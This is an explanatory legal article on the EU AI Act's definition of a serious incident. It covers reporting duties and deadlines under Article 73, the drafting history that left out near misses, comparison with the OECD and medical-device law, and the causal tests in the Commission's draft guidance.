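# The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

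## What is a serious incident under the AI Act, and what must be done about one?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for AI that poses greater risks. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for systems that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Most of these rules govern what a company does before its AI reaches users, but incident reporting concerns what happens afterwards. When an AI system has contributed to a death, or has shut out job applicants because of their ethnicity, the company behind it may have to tell a public authority within days, depending on whether the event meets the Act's definition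 of a "serious incident".

The definition is in Article 3, point 49, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full text. It has three parts:

1. An event, which must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".
2. A causal link. The event must lead to harm, and may do so "directly or indirectly".
3. A harm from a closed list of four, the limbs of the definition:
   - Limb (a) covers life and health: "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".
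   - Limb (b) covers "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", for example a power grid.
   - Limb (c) turns on a breach of law, with or without physical damage: "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
   - Limb (d) covers "serious harm to property or the environment".

All three parts must be present, but any one limb is enough. An exam-scoring system that misreads every paper in a trial run, before any pupil gets a mark, has malfunctioned without causing a serious incident. The limbs set different thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. As written, the text does not require an infringement of fundamental-rights law to be either. The definition also covers only AI *systems*, which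 produce predictions, content or decisions for some use. It has no separate wording for general-purpose *models*, which are components that can go into many such systems.

### Who reports, and to whom

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system or model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity, such as an employer that uses recruitment software it has bought. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules and receive incident reports about high-risk AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

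Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities of the member state where it occurred. If the provider does not know where the incident occurred, the deployer's place of business determines which authorities to notify, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a consultation draft from September 2025. The duty is narrower where other EU laws already require an equivalent report. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Annex I of the Act) or because of its use (Annex III). The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as a product example, and CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software as examples of high-risk uses.

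Article 55(1)(c) applies to a much smaller group, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice for these providers does.

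### The Article 73 deadlines

For high-risk systems the time limit depends on the kind of harm.

| What happened | Latest time for the report, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (limb (b)), or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person (part of limb (a)) | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

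These deadlines are outer limits. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or reasonably likely did, so a provider that finds the cause on day three may not wait until day fifteen. After a death, the report is due as soon as the provider suspects that the system was the cause. A grid failure that kills someone falls into two rows of the table. Article 73 has no rule for which deadline takes precedence, but a provider that reports within two days meets both.

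The reporting deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident, but that moment can be unclear. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that knows of the harm but doubts the link could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance does not define awareness or settle whether a deployer's knowledge can start the provider's deadline. Its summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider, while its passage on infrastructure mentions both.

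Two days is very little time to find out why a complex system failed, so Article 73(5) allows the provider to submit an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. The Act makes this optional ("may"), but under the draft guidance the provider should send an incomplete report whenever it needs one to be on time, particularly when nobody can yet tell whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

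### Deployers, investigations and fines

Providers will often learn of serious incidents from the customers who deploy their systems. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. The Commission considers a provider unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

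One of the Commission's examples under limb (c) is recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their gender. An employer that discovers this has a day to tell the software company. The company then has at most 15 days to report to the authority, or two if the pattern amounts to a widespread infringement. If the company does not reply within a day, the employer must report to the authority itself.

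After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This can conflict with the wish to fix a fault quickly. The Commission would be suspicious of changes such as software updates to the components involved, the overwriting of training data and edits to log files. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. For an incident under limb (c), it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. National authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the Commission, whether or not they have acted on it.

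Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Those figures come from Article 99(4), which applies them to a list of provisions that names Article 16 but not Article 73. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which under Article 17 must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A national authority could use Article 16 to penalise a provider that fails to report an incident, or it could use the penalties that each member state must lay down for any infringement of the Act.

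The AI Office has a more direct route to fines for the AI systems it supervises. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows it to impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breach of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. For smaller companies, a group that the Omnibus extends to "small mid-caps", the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. Under Article 101, the Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

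### What applies in December 2026

An EU law usually enters into force well before anyone has to obey it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm blog post, explains that regulators can enforce a rule from its date of application. The AI Act has several such dates, and the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved some of them.

The Omnibus did not change the definition of a serious incident, which is in Article 3, point 49. The legislators adopted that definition in 2024, and it has applied since 2 February 2025 along with the Act's other definitions. In Article 3, the Omnibus changes point 14, on safety components, and adds two points on company size. The wording of Article 73 is also unchanged, but a new Article 75(1a) changes who receives some reports. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider (or a company in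 the same group) also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. It also has sole supervision of AI systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. If a system in either group is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities, by the same deadlines.

The duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report describes the year in between as a grace period for companies that had signed the Code of Practice. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a press report that the Commission has asked OpenAI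 and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

The European Union's Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page lists it under that date. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73.

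Two other passages of the Omnibus support this reading. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III's start date only if their design changes significantly from that date on (providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case). For machinery, which the Omnibus moves to a separate law, the legislators want rules equivalent to Article 73 by 2 August 2028, expressly to align with the start of the high-risk rules. The better view is that a maker of recruitment software does not in practice have to report in December 2026, and that the duty takes effect on the two postponed dates, although the legislators could have postponed Article 73 by name and did not, which favours a stricter reading. The deployer's duty is clearly postponed, because Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter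 III and moves with it.

Many of the authorities that would receive the reports are not ready either. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025. In the summer of 2026, FPF could name only a few countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, that had notified the Commission of their single point of contact.

### The status of the draft guidance

The Act's definition is just over sixty words long and leaves terms such as "serious" open to interpretation. Article 73(7) therefore obliged the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 26 September 2025, together with a reporting template. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. No final version had appeared by August 2026.

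The draft guidance is the fullest official reading of the definition, and providers and national authorities are likely to rely on it, but it does not bind courts. Article 73(7) empowers the Commission to help providers comply, not to change what Article 3(49) means. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on that meaning, and a judge could read part of the definition more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does. The draft is also unfinished. Several of its lists end in an ellipsis in square brackets, and the paragraph on when a provider must communicate with the bodies that certify products breaks off after a colon.

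It covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission explicitly excludes the Article 55 duty, reasoning that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". For incidents with general-purpose models, it refers providers to the Code of Practice, separate guidelines and a dedicated reporting template, which it published on 4 November 2025.

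## Where did the definition come from, and why does it leave out near misses?

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use, and the software puts a caller with a heart attack at the back of the queue. If nobody notices and the caller dies, the provider must report it within ten days. If a dispatcher spots the mistake and the ambulance arrives in time, the provider doesn't have to report it under Article 73, because the same failure has not led to any harm on the Act's list. A near miss is a failure like this one, which could have become a serious incident but was caught in time.

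The Commission's April 2021 proposal covered near misses through a phrase from medical-device law. The phrase was dropped during the negotiations, and the drafting papers contain very little explanation of why.

### The medical-device model

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments on the proposal, reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 3(44) of the proposal defined a serious incident as "any incident that directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to one of the listed harms. Article 2(65) of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation has the same phrase with "led" in place of "leads". Its list covers death, a serious deterioration in someone's health and a serious public health threat. The Commission kept death and serious damage to health, left out the public health threat, and added harm to property, the environment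 and critical infrastructure.

The phrase is older than the 2017 Regulation. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices dealt with faults that "might lead to or might have led to" a death or a serious deterioration in health. Device makers had therefore worked with such wording for almost thirty years when the Commission borrowed it.

The Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident in two steps. It first defines an "incident", which includes any malfunction of a device or deterioration in its performance, and then counts the incident as serious if it led, or might have led, to serious harm. An infusion pump that delivers ten times the set dose has malfunctioned, and its manufacturer must report that even if a nurse disconnects the pump before the patient is harmed. The AI Act took over only the second step and has never defined "incident". In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles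 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), the Council's compilation of comments from member states, France pointed out that several terms were defined differently in the proposal and in device law, and that companies could not tell which definition applied. It suggested that both should apply.

Article 73 keeps the three reporting periods from the medical device rules, which give manufacturers two days to report a serious public health threat, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. On near misses, though, the final Act is closer to the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which covers ordinary consumer goods. That regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents that resulted in death or serious effects on health, but not accidents that nearly happened.

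### Four versions of the definition

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each adopted a position on the Commission's proposal before negotiating the final text.

| Version | Covers events that "might have led" to harm? | Fundamental rights | Must infrastructure disruption be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Yes | Not in the definition; a separate reporting duty in Article 62 | Yes |
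| Council general approach, December 2022 | No | In the definition: breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect them | Yes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Yes | In the definition: breach of the rights themselves, as EU law protects them | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | No | In the definition: infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect them | Yes |

The fundamental-rights limb was originally outside the definition. Article 62 of the Commission's proposal, the forerunner of Article 73, required providers to report serious incidents and any "malfunctioning" that breached obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that the Slovenian presidency circulated that November, brought these malfunctions into the definition. It expanded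 "incident" to "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and made the breach of fundamental-rights obligations a limb of its own. It also gave property and the environment a separate limb, which produced the four-part list now in the Act.

This helps to explain why the final text, oddly, counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident without requiring the breach to be serious. The Commission's proposal treated these breaches as separate from serious incidents and required providers to report both. The Council then moved the breaches into the definition of a serious incident, but nobody added the word "serious" to them. It is unclear whether anyone intended this, and the presidency's summary of its main changes does not mention the addition.

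The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records that the Council unanimously adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. By then, its text no longer included the words "might have led or might lead". Parliament kept those words in its amendments, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's own summary. It also made the definition broader than the Council's by removing "irreversible" from the part on infrastructure, so a serious power cut would have counted even if engineers restored the supply the next day.

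The final text follows the Council on all three points in the table. The later changes were smaller. "Damage" became "harm", and "management and operation" of infrastructure became "management or operation", so a disruption of either is enough.

### Reasons on the record

Estonia came closest to a recorded objection. In the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* comments, it wrote that including "might have led or might lead" created "some uncertainty", and asked for clarification, for example in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law). Neither Estonia nor any other government whose comments on the definition are public asked the Council to delete the words. Italy suggested a change to the part on death and health, but not to the opening phrase.

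Several governments wanted the definition to cover more. Poland proposed adding damage to a person's dignity or privacy. Belgium asked whether a serious incident could include damage to someone's identity and rights, and gave the example of an AI system that merges the files of twins with the same name and date of birth. If the error goes unnoticed, one twin could lose social security rights. Belgium also asked whether harm to companies would count, since "person" seemed to mean only human beings.

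Poland raised a different gap, the missing definition of "incident". One of its drafts would have required "a real negative impact" on the security, resilience or trustworthiness of the AI system. That wording would not have excluded near misses, because an attack can do real damage to a system's security without injuring anyone.

The Council may have cut the phrase to remove the uncertainty Estonia had complained about, but a single request for clarification is weak evidence, and the released comments contain redactions. In the final Act, recital 155 introduces the reporting duty and repeats the list of harms, but does not explain why potential harm is not enough. There is also no recorded reason why Parliament gave way in the negotiations.

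### The OECD's definitions

In May 2024, as the EU was completing the Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Its definitions draw partly on the EU's own draft, so the two lists of harms are much alike. But the OECD has separate terms for harm that has happened and harm that has not:

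- An **AI hazard** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.
- An **AI incident** is an event in which it directly or indirectly does lead to harm, of whatever severity.
- A **serious AI incident** is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

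In these terms, the misranked emergency call is a hazard if the dispatcher catches it and a serious AI incident if the caller dies. The AI Act has a term only for the second outcome. The European Commission notes in its draft guidance that the Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious.

The two texts differ on rights. The OECD definition requires "a serious violation of human rights" or "a serious breach" of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Limb (c) of the Act's definition does not use the word "serious". Read literally, it therefore covers breaches that the OECD would class as ordinary AI incidents, although the draft guidance interprets it as having a threshold.

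In other respects, the OECD's definition is broader. It counts harm from the development of an AI system as well as from its use or malfunction, and it includes harm to communities, which limb (d) does not mention. The OECD can use broad categories because it is classifying events, and companies face no fine for failing to match them. The Commission says it wants to align incident monitoring under the Act with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". That will be difficult for near misses, since authorities cannot count hazards that nobody has to report to them.

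### Fewer warnings, and fewer reports

According to the European Commission's draft guidance, the first purpose of Article 73 is to create "an early warning system" that helps authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks early. Excluding near misses makes this harder, because reporting then depends partly on luck and on how alert the deployer's staff are. If dispatchers have corrected the same ranking error thirty times, the authority may hear nothing until they miss it once. If two providers sell equally faulty software, the one with more attentive customers may have nothing to report.

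A report after the first death can still be an early warning for other people. If forty cities use the same software, it may prevent deaths in the other thirty-nine. But it comes too late to help the first victim, so it is a weaker form of early warning than the 2021 proposal offered.

The main argument for the narrower text is that the broader one would have been hard to apply. The draft guidance lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. With "might lead" in the definition, the maker of call-ranking software would have had to consider whether each misclassification could have led to a death, and often it could have. It is usually much easier to establish that someone died or a substation was wrecked than that either could have happened, although the provider may still struggle to prove the cause.

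The Commission also says that focusing on serious incidents has an important "filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action from them. This is a reason to leave out minor events, but it applies less clearly to near misses. Placing a heart attack patient at the back of the queue is not a minor event, and most authorities would presumably want to know about it.

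Medical device law suggests that near-miss reporting can work, although an AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day may produce many more borderline cases than a medical pump. The legislators had options between the 2021 wording and complete exclusion. They could have kept "might have led", which concerns events that have already occurred, and deleted only the more speculative "might lead". They could have defined near misses and made reporting them voluntary, as the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity does. Or they could have copied another part of the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious. The need for a clear trigger justifies some limit on near-miss reporting, but given these alternatives, it does not obviously justify excluding near misses completely.

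### When authorities may hear of a near miss anyway

Information can also reach the authorities outside Article 73. Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities, even if nobody has been harmed. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(5) when they have reason to think that a system presents such a risk.

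A near miss can reveal a risk of this kind, so the provider of the ambulance service's system might still have to contact the authority. But that duty depends on an assessment of the whole system. A provider could decide that one misranked call falls within an acceptable error rate and not report it, whereas under the 2021 definition the call would have been reportable by itself. Both articles are also in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, so they impose no duties yet.

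Some sector laws do cover near misses. AI software that is itself a medical device remains subject to the Medical Device Regulation, and its manufacturer must report an error that might have led to a patient's death even if a doctor caught it. For such products, Article 73 requires reports only under limb (c), so the AI Act does not change the near-miss rule for patient safety. Operators of critical infrastructure must notify authorities of incidents that have the potential to disrupt essential services significantly, but this duty does not extend to the companies that made their AI. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice makes some use of near-miss data.

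Two phrases in the Act do little to bring near misses under Article 73. A provider must report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused a serious incident, but that likelihood concerns the cause, and the harm must already have occurred. The definition of a widespread infringement includes conduct that is merely "likely to harm" people's collective interests, but the European Commission takes the view that a widespread infringement triggers the two-day deadline only if it is also a serious incident. In practice, that leaves room for near misses mainly under limb (c) of the serious incident definition, where a provider or deployer can break the law before anyone has suffered a measurable loss.

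## What must go wrong with an AI system, and how must it be linked to the harm?

For harm to count as a serious incident, the definition also requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system and a direct or indirect link from it to the harm. A patient's death in a hospital that uses AI is therefore not enough by itself. The Act explains neither requirement, but the European Commission's draft guidance covers both in eight short paragraphs. The draft sets a low bar for what counts as an incident, but leaves unclear how probable the link to the harm must be and what happens when a user's mistake also contributed to the harm.

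### Incidents and malfunctions

AI researchers had not agreed on a definition of "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so the Commission had no settled meaning to adopt from them. The paper's working definition is based on effects and covers events that caused or could have caused real-world harm. Other EU laws define the word for their own purposes. In the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, it means an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The Medical Device Regulation has a wider definition, which covers malfunctions, undesirable side effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer and user errors caused by a device's ergonomics.

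The European Commission cites both definitions, notes that they do not apply to the AI Act, and describes an incident as "a not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". It considers a system to have malfunctioned if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system can therefore cause a serious incident by producing no output, for example if emergency-call software goes down and a caller dies in the resulting confusion.

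Read literally, "incident or malfunctioning" implies that a malfunction is not an incident. The Commission notes this but advises against a strict distinction because, in its view, the second word merely emphasises malfunctions. A simpler explanation, from the drafting history, is that the Council joined the two words when it merged two separate reporting duties. In the final text, either an incident or a malfunction is enough for any of the four limbs.

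The two tests for a malfunction can give different answers. Suppose the documentation for a screening tool states that it detects 90% of tumours. Among 1,000 patients with a tumour, it will miss about 100, which is consistent with its documented performance. But each miss is a misclassification, the first item on the Commission's list, and the tool's purpose is to find tumours. Each of the 100 should therefore count as an incident or malfunction. Otherwise a provider could reduce the number of reports it must make by documenting a lower detection rate.

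BSA (2025), the trade association of the business software industry, objected to this breadth. It warned that having to report "every time an AI model hiccups" would make the system noisy and costly, and serious incidents harder to spot. But a misclassification that harms nobody is not reportable, however broadly the Commission defines "incident". The burden is more likely to come from the investigation, since the provider of the screening tool has to find out which of the 100 missed patients were seriously harmed.

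In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, also rejected the list of examples, citing duplicate reporting. It wanted the Commission to clarify which events are not reportable because companies already report them under other laws. This is a fair request but has little to do with the meaning of "incident".

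### Systems that harm people while working as designed

A company might train recruitment software on its customers' past hiring decisions. If the customers mostly hired men for technical jobs, the software learns to rank women lower. It still works as its documentation describes, predicting with the stated accuracy which applicants the customer's managers would have shortlisted. If an incident is an unplanned deviation in performance, the company could argue that no incident has occurred and that it has nothing to report, even if the software has turned away many women.

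The European Commission evidently does not want this result. Recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender appears twice in the draft guidance, first as an example of indirect causation and later as an infringement that providers should report. Neither passage mentions a technical fault. Some other examples are even harder to describe as deviations. In one, software that decides where to cut electricity uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts power to poorer areas. In another, a credit model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from predominantly minority neighbourhoods. Somebody chose those variables, or at least left them in, and the software uses them as its developers built it to.

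Part of the company's argument fails because a malfunction includes any function that does not perform as intended, and most providers intend their software to find good candidates, not to exclude women. The Act also requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for specific groups of people and foreseeable risks of discrimination, so a tool that discriminates may not perform as described in its documentation. Neither point applies when the discrimination is deliberate. If a provider adds a filter that rejects everyone over 50 because a customer asked for one, the software performs as intended, so on the Commission's description this discrimination would be less likely to be reportable than accidental discrimination.

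"Incident" is better read as wider than "malfunctioning", so that it includes harmful results of a system's normal operation. If every incident had to be a departure from the intended performance, "malfunctioning" would already cover nearly all of them and "incident" would add very little. The OECD's definition supports this reading because it covers harm from the ordinary use of an AI system. The Commission could solve the problem by deleting its sentence about deviations. If the sentence stays, a provider could use it to argue that it doesn't have to report harm from normal operation, but the argument would be weak because the Commission's own examples contradict it.

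AFME submitted a recruitment case that avoids the difficulty. Recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model acquires a new bias after an update to that model, and repeatedly rejects candidates from one group. Its performance has changed at an identifiable moment, which is a deviation under any interpretation. AFME's other case, in which faulty input data leads to wrong credit scores for clients from one area, also begins with a technical fault. Such cases are probably easier to notice than a bias present from the first day, which can't be compared with any earlier performance.

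### The causal test

Under paragraph 13 of the draft guidance, a system's failure is a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without the failure. Lawyers call this a but-for test. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had worked properly, not with what would have happened without the system. If a screening tool misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, the hospital may be no worse off for using it, but the miss is still a cause of the harm if a correct result would have prevented it. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by showing that its product is better than people on average.

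The words "in its concrete form" closely match a formula that German criminal courts use. They are there because everybody dies eventually, so the question is whether this death would have happened at this time and in this way without the failure. A failure that brings someone's death forward by a year is a cause of that death.

The link can also be indirect, which the European Commission explains as "secondary effects". It gives four examples:

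- An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a doctor relies on the analysis to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor does not detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
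- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who pass.

In all four, the AI system produces information that a person or organisation then acts on. Many of the high-risk uses in Annex III work like this. If a human decision always broke the causal link, the definition would hardly apply to credit scoring or recruitment, and would mainly cover AI that controls machines directly.

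The examples differ in how much the people contribute. The doctor still sees the patient and could question the analysis, whereas the employer never looks at the discarded applications, so nobody can correct the error. The examples also differ in how fully they meet the but-for test. In the low-risk example, the Commission specifies that the doctor would easily have found the condition otherwise. In the loan example, it doesn't specify that the loan would otherwise have been approved, and a lender might have refused it anyway because the applicant's income was too low. A refused loan is also not on the Act's list of harms, so it can be part of a serious incident only if the refusal infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights.

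AFME also disagreed with these examples. It said the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" was confusing without quantitative criteria, and asked for clarification.

Another criticism is that the test is too simple. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) summarise their submission to the consultation. They argue that the draft assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a one-to-one link between cause and harm, although AI systems increasingly interact and their combined effects can build up gradually. They want the Commission to state that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems.

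The but-for test works for some of these cases. If two systems that manage a power grid react to each other and destroy a substation, which neither would have done alone, each is a cause and both providers have to report. The test does not work when either system's failure would have been enough. The substation would still have been destroyed if only one of them had failed, so strictly speaking neither failure is a cause. The Commission could fix this in one sentence. It could also copy the OECD's phrase "series of events" to cover harm that builds up.

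The examples Fernández Ashman and her co-authors give are less persuasive than their argument. They cite pricing algorithms that pushed up German fuel prices and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. Both show that interacting systems can cause damage that none of them would have caused alone. But Annex III lists neither fuel pricing nor share trading, and market losses do not fit easily into any of the four limbs of the definition, so a better causal test would probably not have made either event reportable under Article 73.

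### A missed tumour

An example with numbers makes AFME's request for quantitative criteria easier to assess. A hospital uses AI software to screen scans for cancer. The software marks a scan as clear although it shows a tumour, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient later dies of the cancer. Timely detection would have had a 60% chance of preventing the death in case A, and a 30% chance in case B, where the tumour was more aggressive.

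Nobody can be certain in either case that the patient would have lived. The European Commission allows for this by adding in brackets that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". "Respectively" makes little sense here and may be a literal translation of the German *beziehungsweise*, which often means "or". If so, the phrase contains two standards, and the Commission does not explain which one applies.

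| Standard | Case A (60%) | Case B (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the patient would have lived | Not met | Not met |
| More probable than not (over 50%) | Met | Not met |
| Reasonable likelihood of a causal link, Article 73(2) | Met | Arguable |
| Suspicion of a causal link after a death, Article 73(4) | Met | Met |

Case A meets the more-probable-than-not standard, because the patient would have survived in six out of ten such cases. Case B does not, because the patient would probably have died anyway.

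Article 73(2) may change the answer for case B. It requires a report once the provider has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in ordinary English something can be reasonably likely without being more likely than not. Many people would call a 30% chance of rain a reasonable likelihood when deciding whether to take an umbrella. But there is some evidence against such a low threshold. The Medical Device Regulation, which the legislators followed closely elsewhere in Article 73, requires a report when a causal relationship is "reasonably possible". "Likelihood" is stronger than "possible", and the legislators may have chosen it deliberately.

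It is also unclear what the phrase "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73(2) governs. The Commission treats it as part of the test for what is reportable, citing the provision when it writes that an incident must be causal "or likely to be causal". On a narrower reading, the phrase only determines when the report is due. The definition still requires that the incident "leads to" harm, but a provider must report a reasonable likelihood before the evidence is complete. On this reading, if the evidence is complete and the probability of a causal link is still 30%, there has been no serious incident.

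This matters less for deaths, because Article 73(4) applies instead and the provider need only suspect a causal link. A 30% chance that the software's mistake caused the patient's death is surely enough for suspicion. The provider in case B should therefore report, and if it takes the narrower view, it can explain in its complete report that the patient would probably have died anyway. If the patient had survived with serious harm to their health, Article 73(2) would apply, and whether the provider had to report would be open to dispute.

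The purpose of the duty favours the lower threshold. Consider 100 deaths like the one in case B. Timely detection would have prevented about 30 of them, but a provider that applied the more-probable-than-not standard to each death separately would report none. Under the lower threshold it would report all 100, including about 70 people who would have died anyway. That is acceptable because a report is not a finding of liability, though the same threshold would be a poor basis for making the provider pay compensation for every death. If the provider reported none, the authority would have no way of seeing that about 30 people had died because of the software.

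Indirect causation makes the high threshold even harder to meet, because every human step adds uncertainty. In case A, the 60% figure applies only if somebody would have acted on a correct result. If there was a 90% chance that the radiologist would have followed the software's warning, the chance that a correct result would have saved the patient is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the radiologist's chance of following it was 80%, the result is 48%, and case A no longer meets the standard. A provider that wants a figure below 50% can often find another uncertain step to include in the calculation.

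The words "in its concrete form" have the opposite effect. Suppose that in case B, timely detection would have had a 30% chance of saving the patient and a further 40% chance of giving them another year of life. There is then a 70% chance that this death would not have happened when it did, so even case B meets the stricter standard. The Commission may not have intended this, but it follows from the test it chose.

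Software that screens scans for cancer is normally a medical device, so its provider would report the death under device law instead of the AI Act. The same is probably true of the two medical examples in paragraph 13, which make up half of the Commission's illustrations of indirect causation. The calculation still matters for systems outside device law. For example, if software delays an ambulance by ten minutes, doctors may be able to say only that a faster response would have improved the caller's chances.

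### Misuse and user error

In paragraph 14, the European Commission treats an AI system as the cause of an incident only if someone used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Article 3(49) does not contain this limit.

The two halves of the sentence conflict if the comma in "wrong, unexpected use" means "or". The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with the intended purpose, but which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. All such misuse is therefore wrong use, and the second half would exclude everything that the first half includes. If the comma means "and", the exclusion covers only use that is both wrong and unexpected, and the sentence is consistent. This reading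 is more sensible, but a provider could easily quote the phrase in the other sense.

Much then depends on what a provider ought to expect. Hospitals without a children's product will sometimes use a tool designed for adults on a child's scan. The instructions may well warn against this, but such a warning is, if anything, evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse before they sell the product, so the provider's risk file will often show what it expected.

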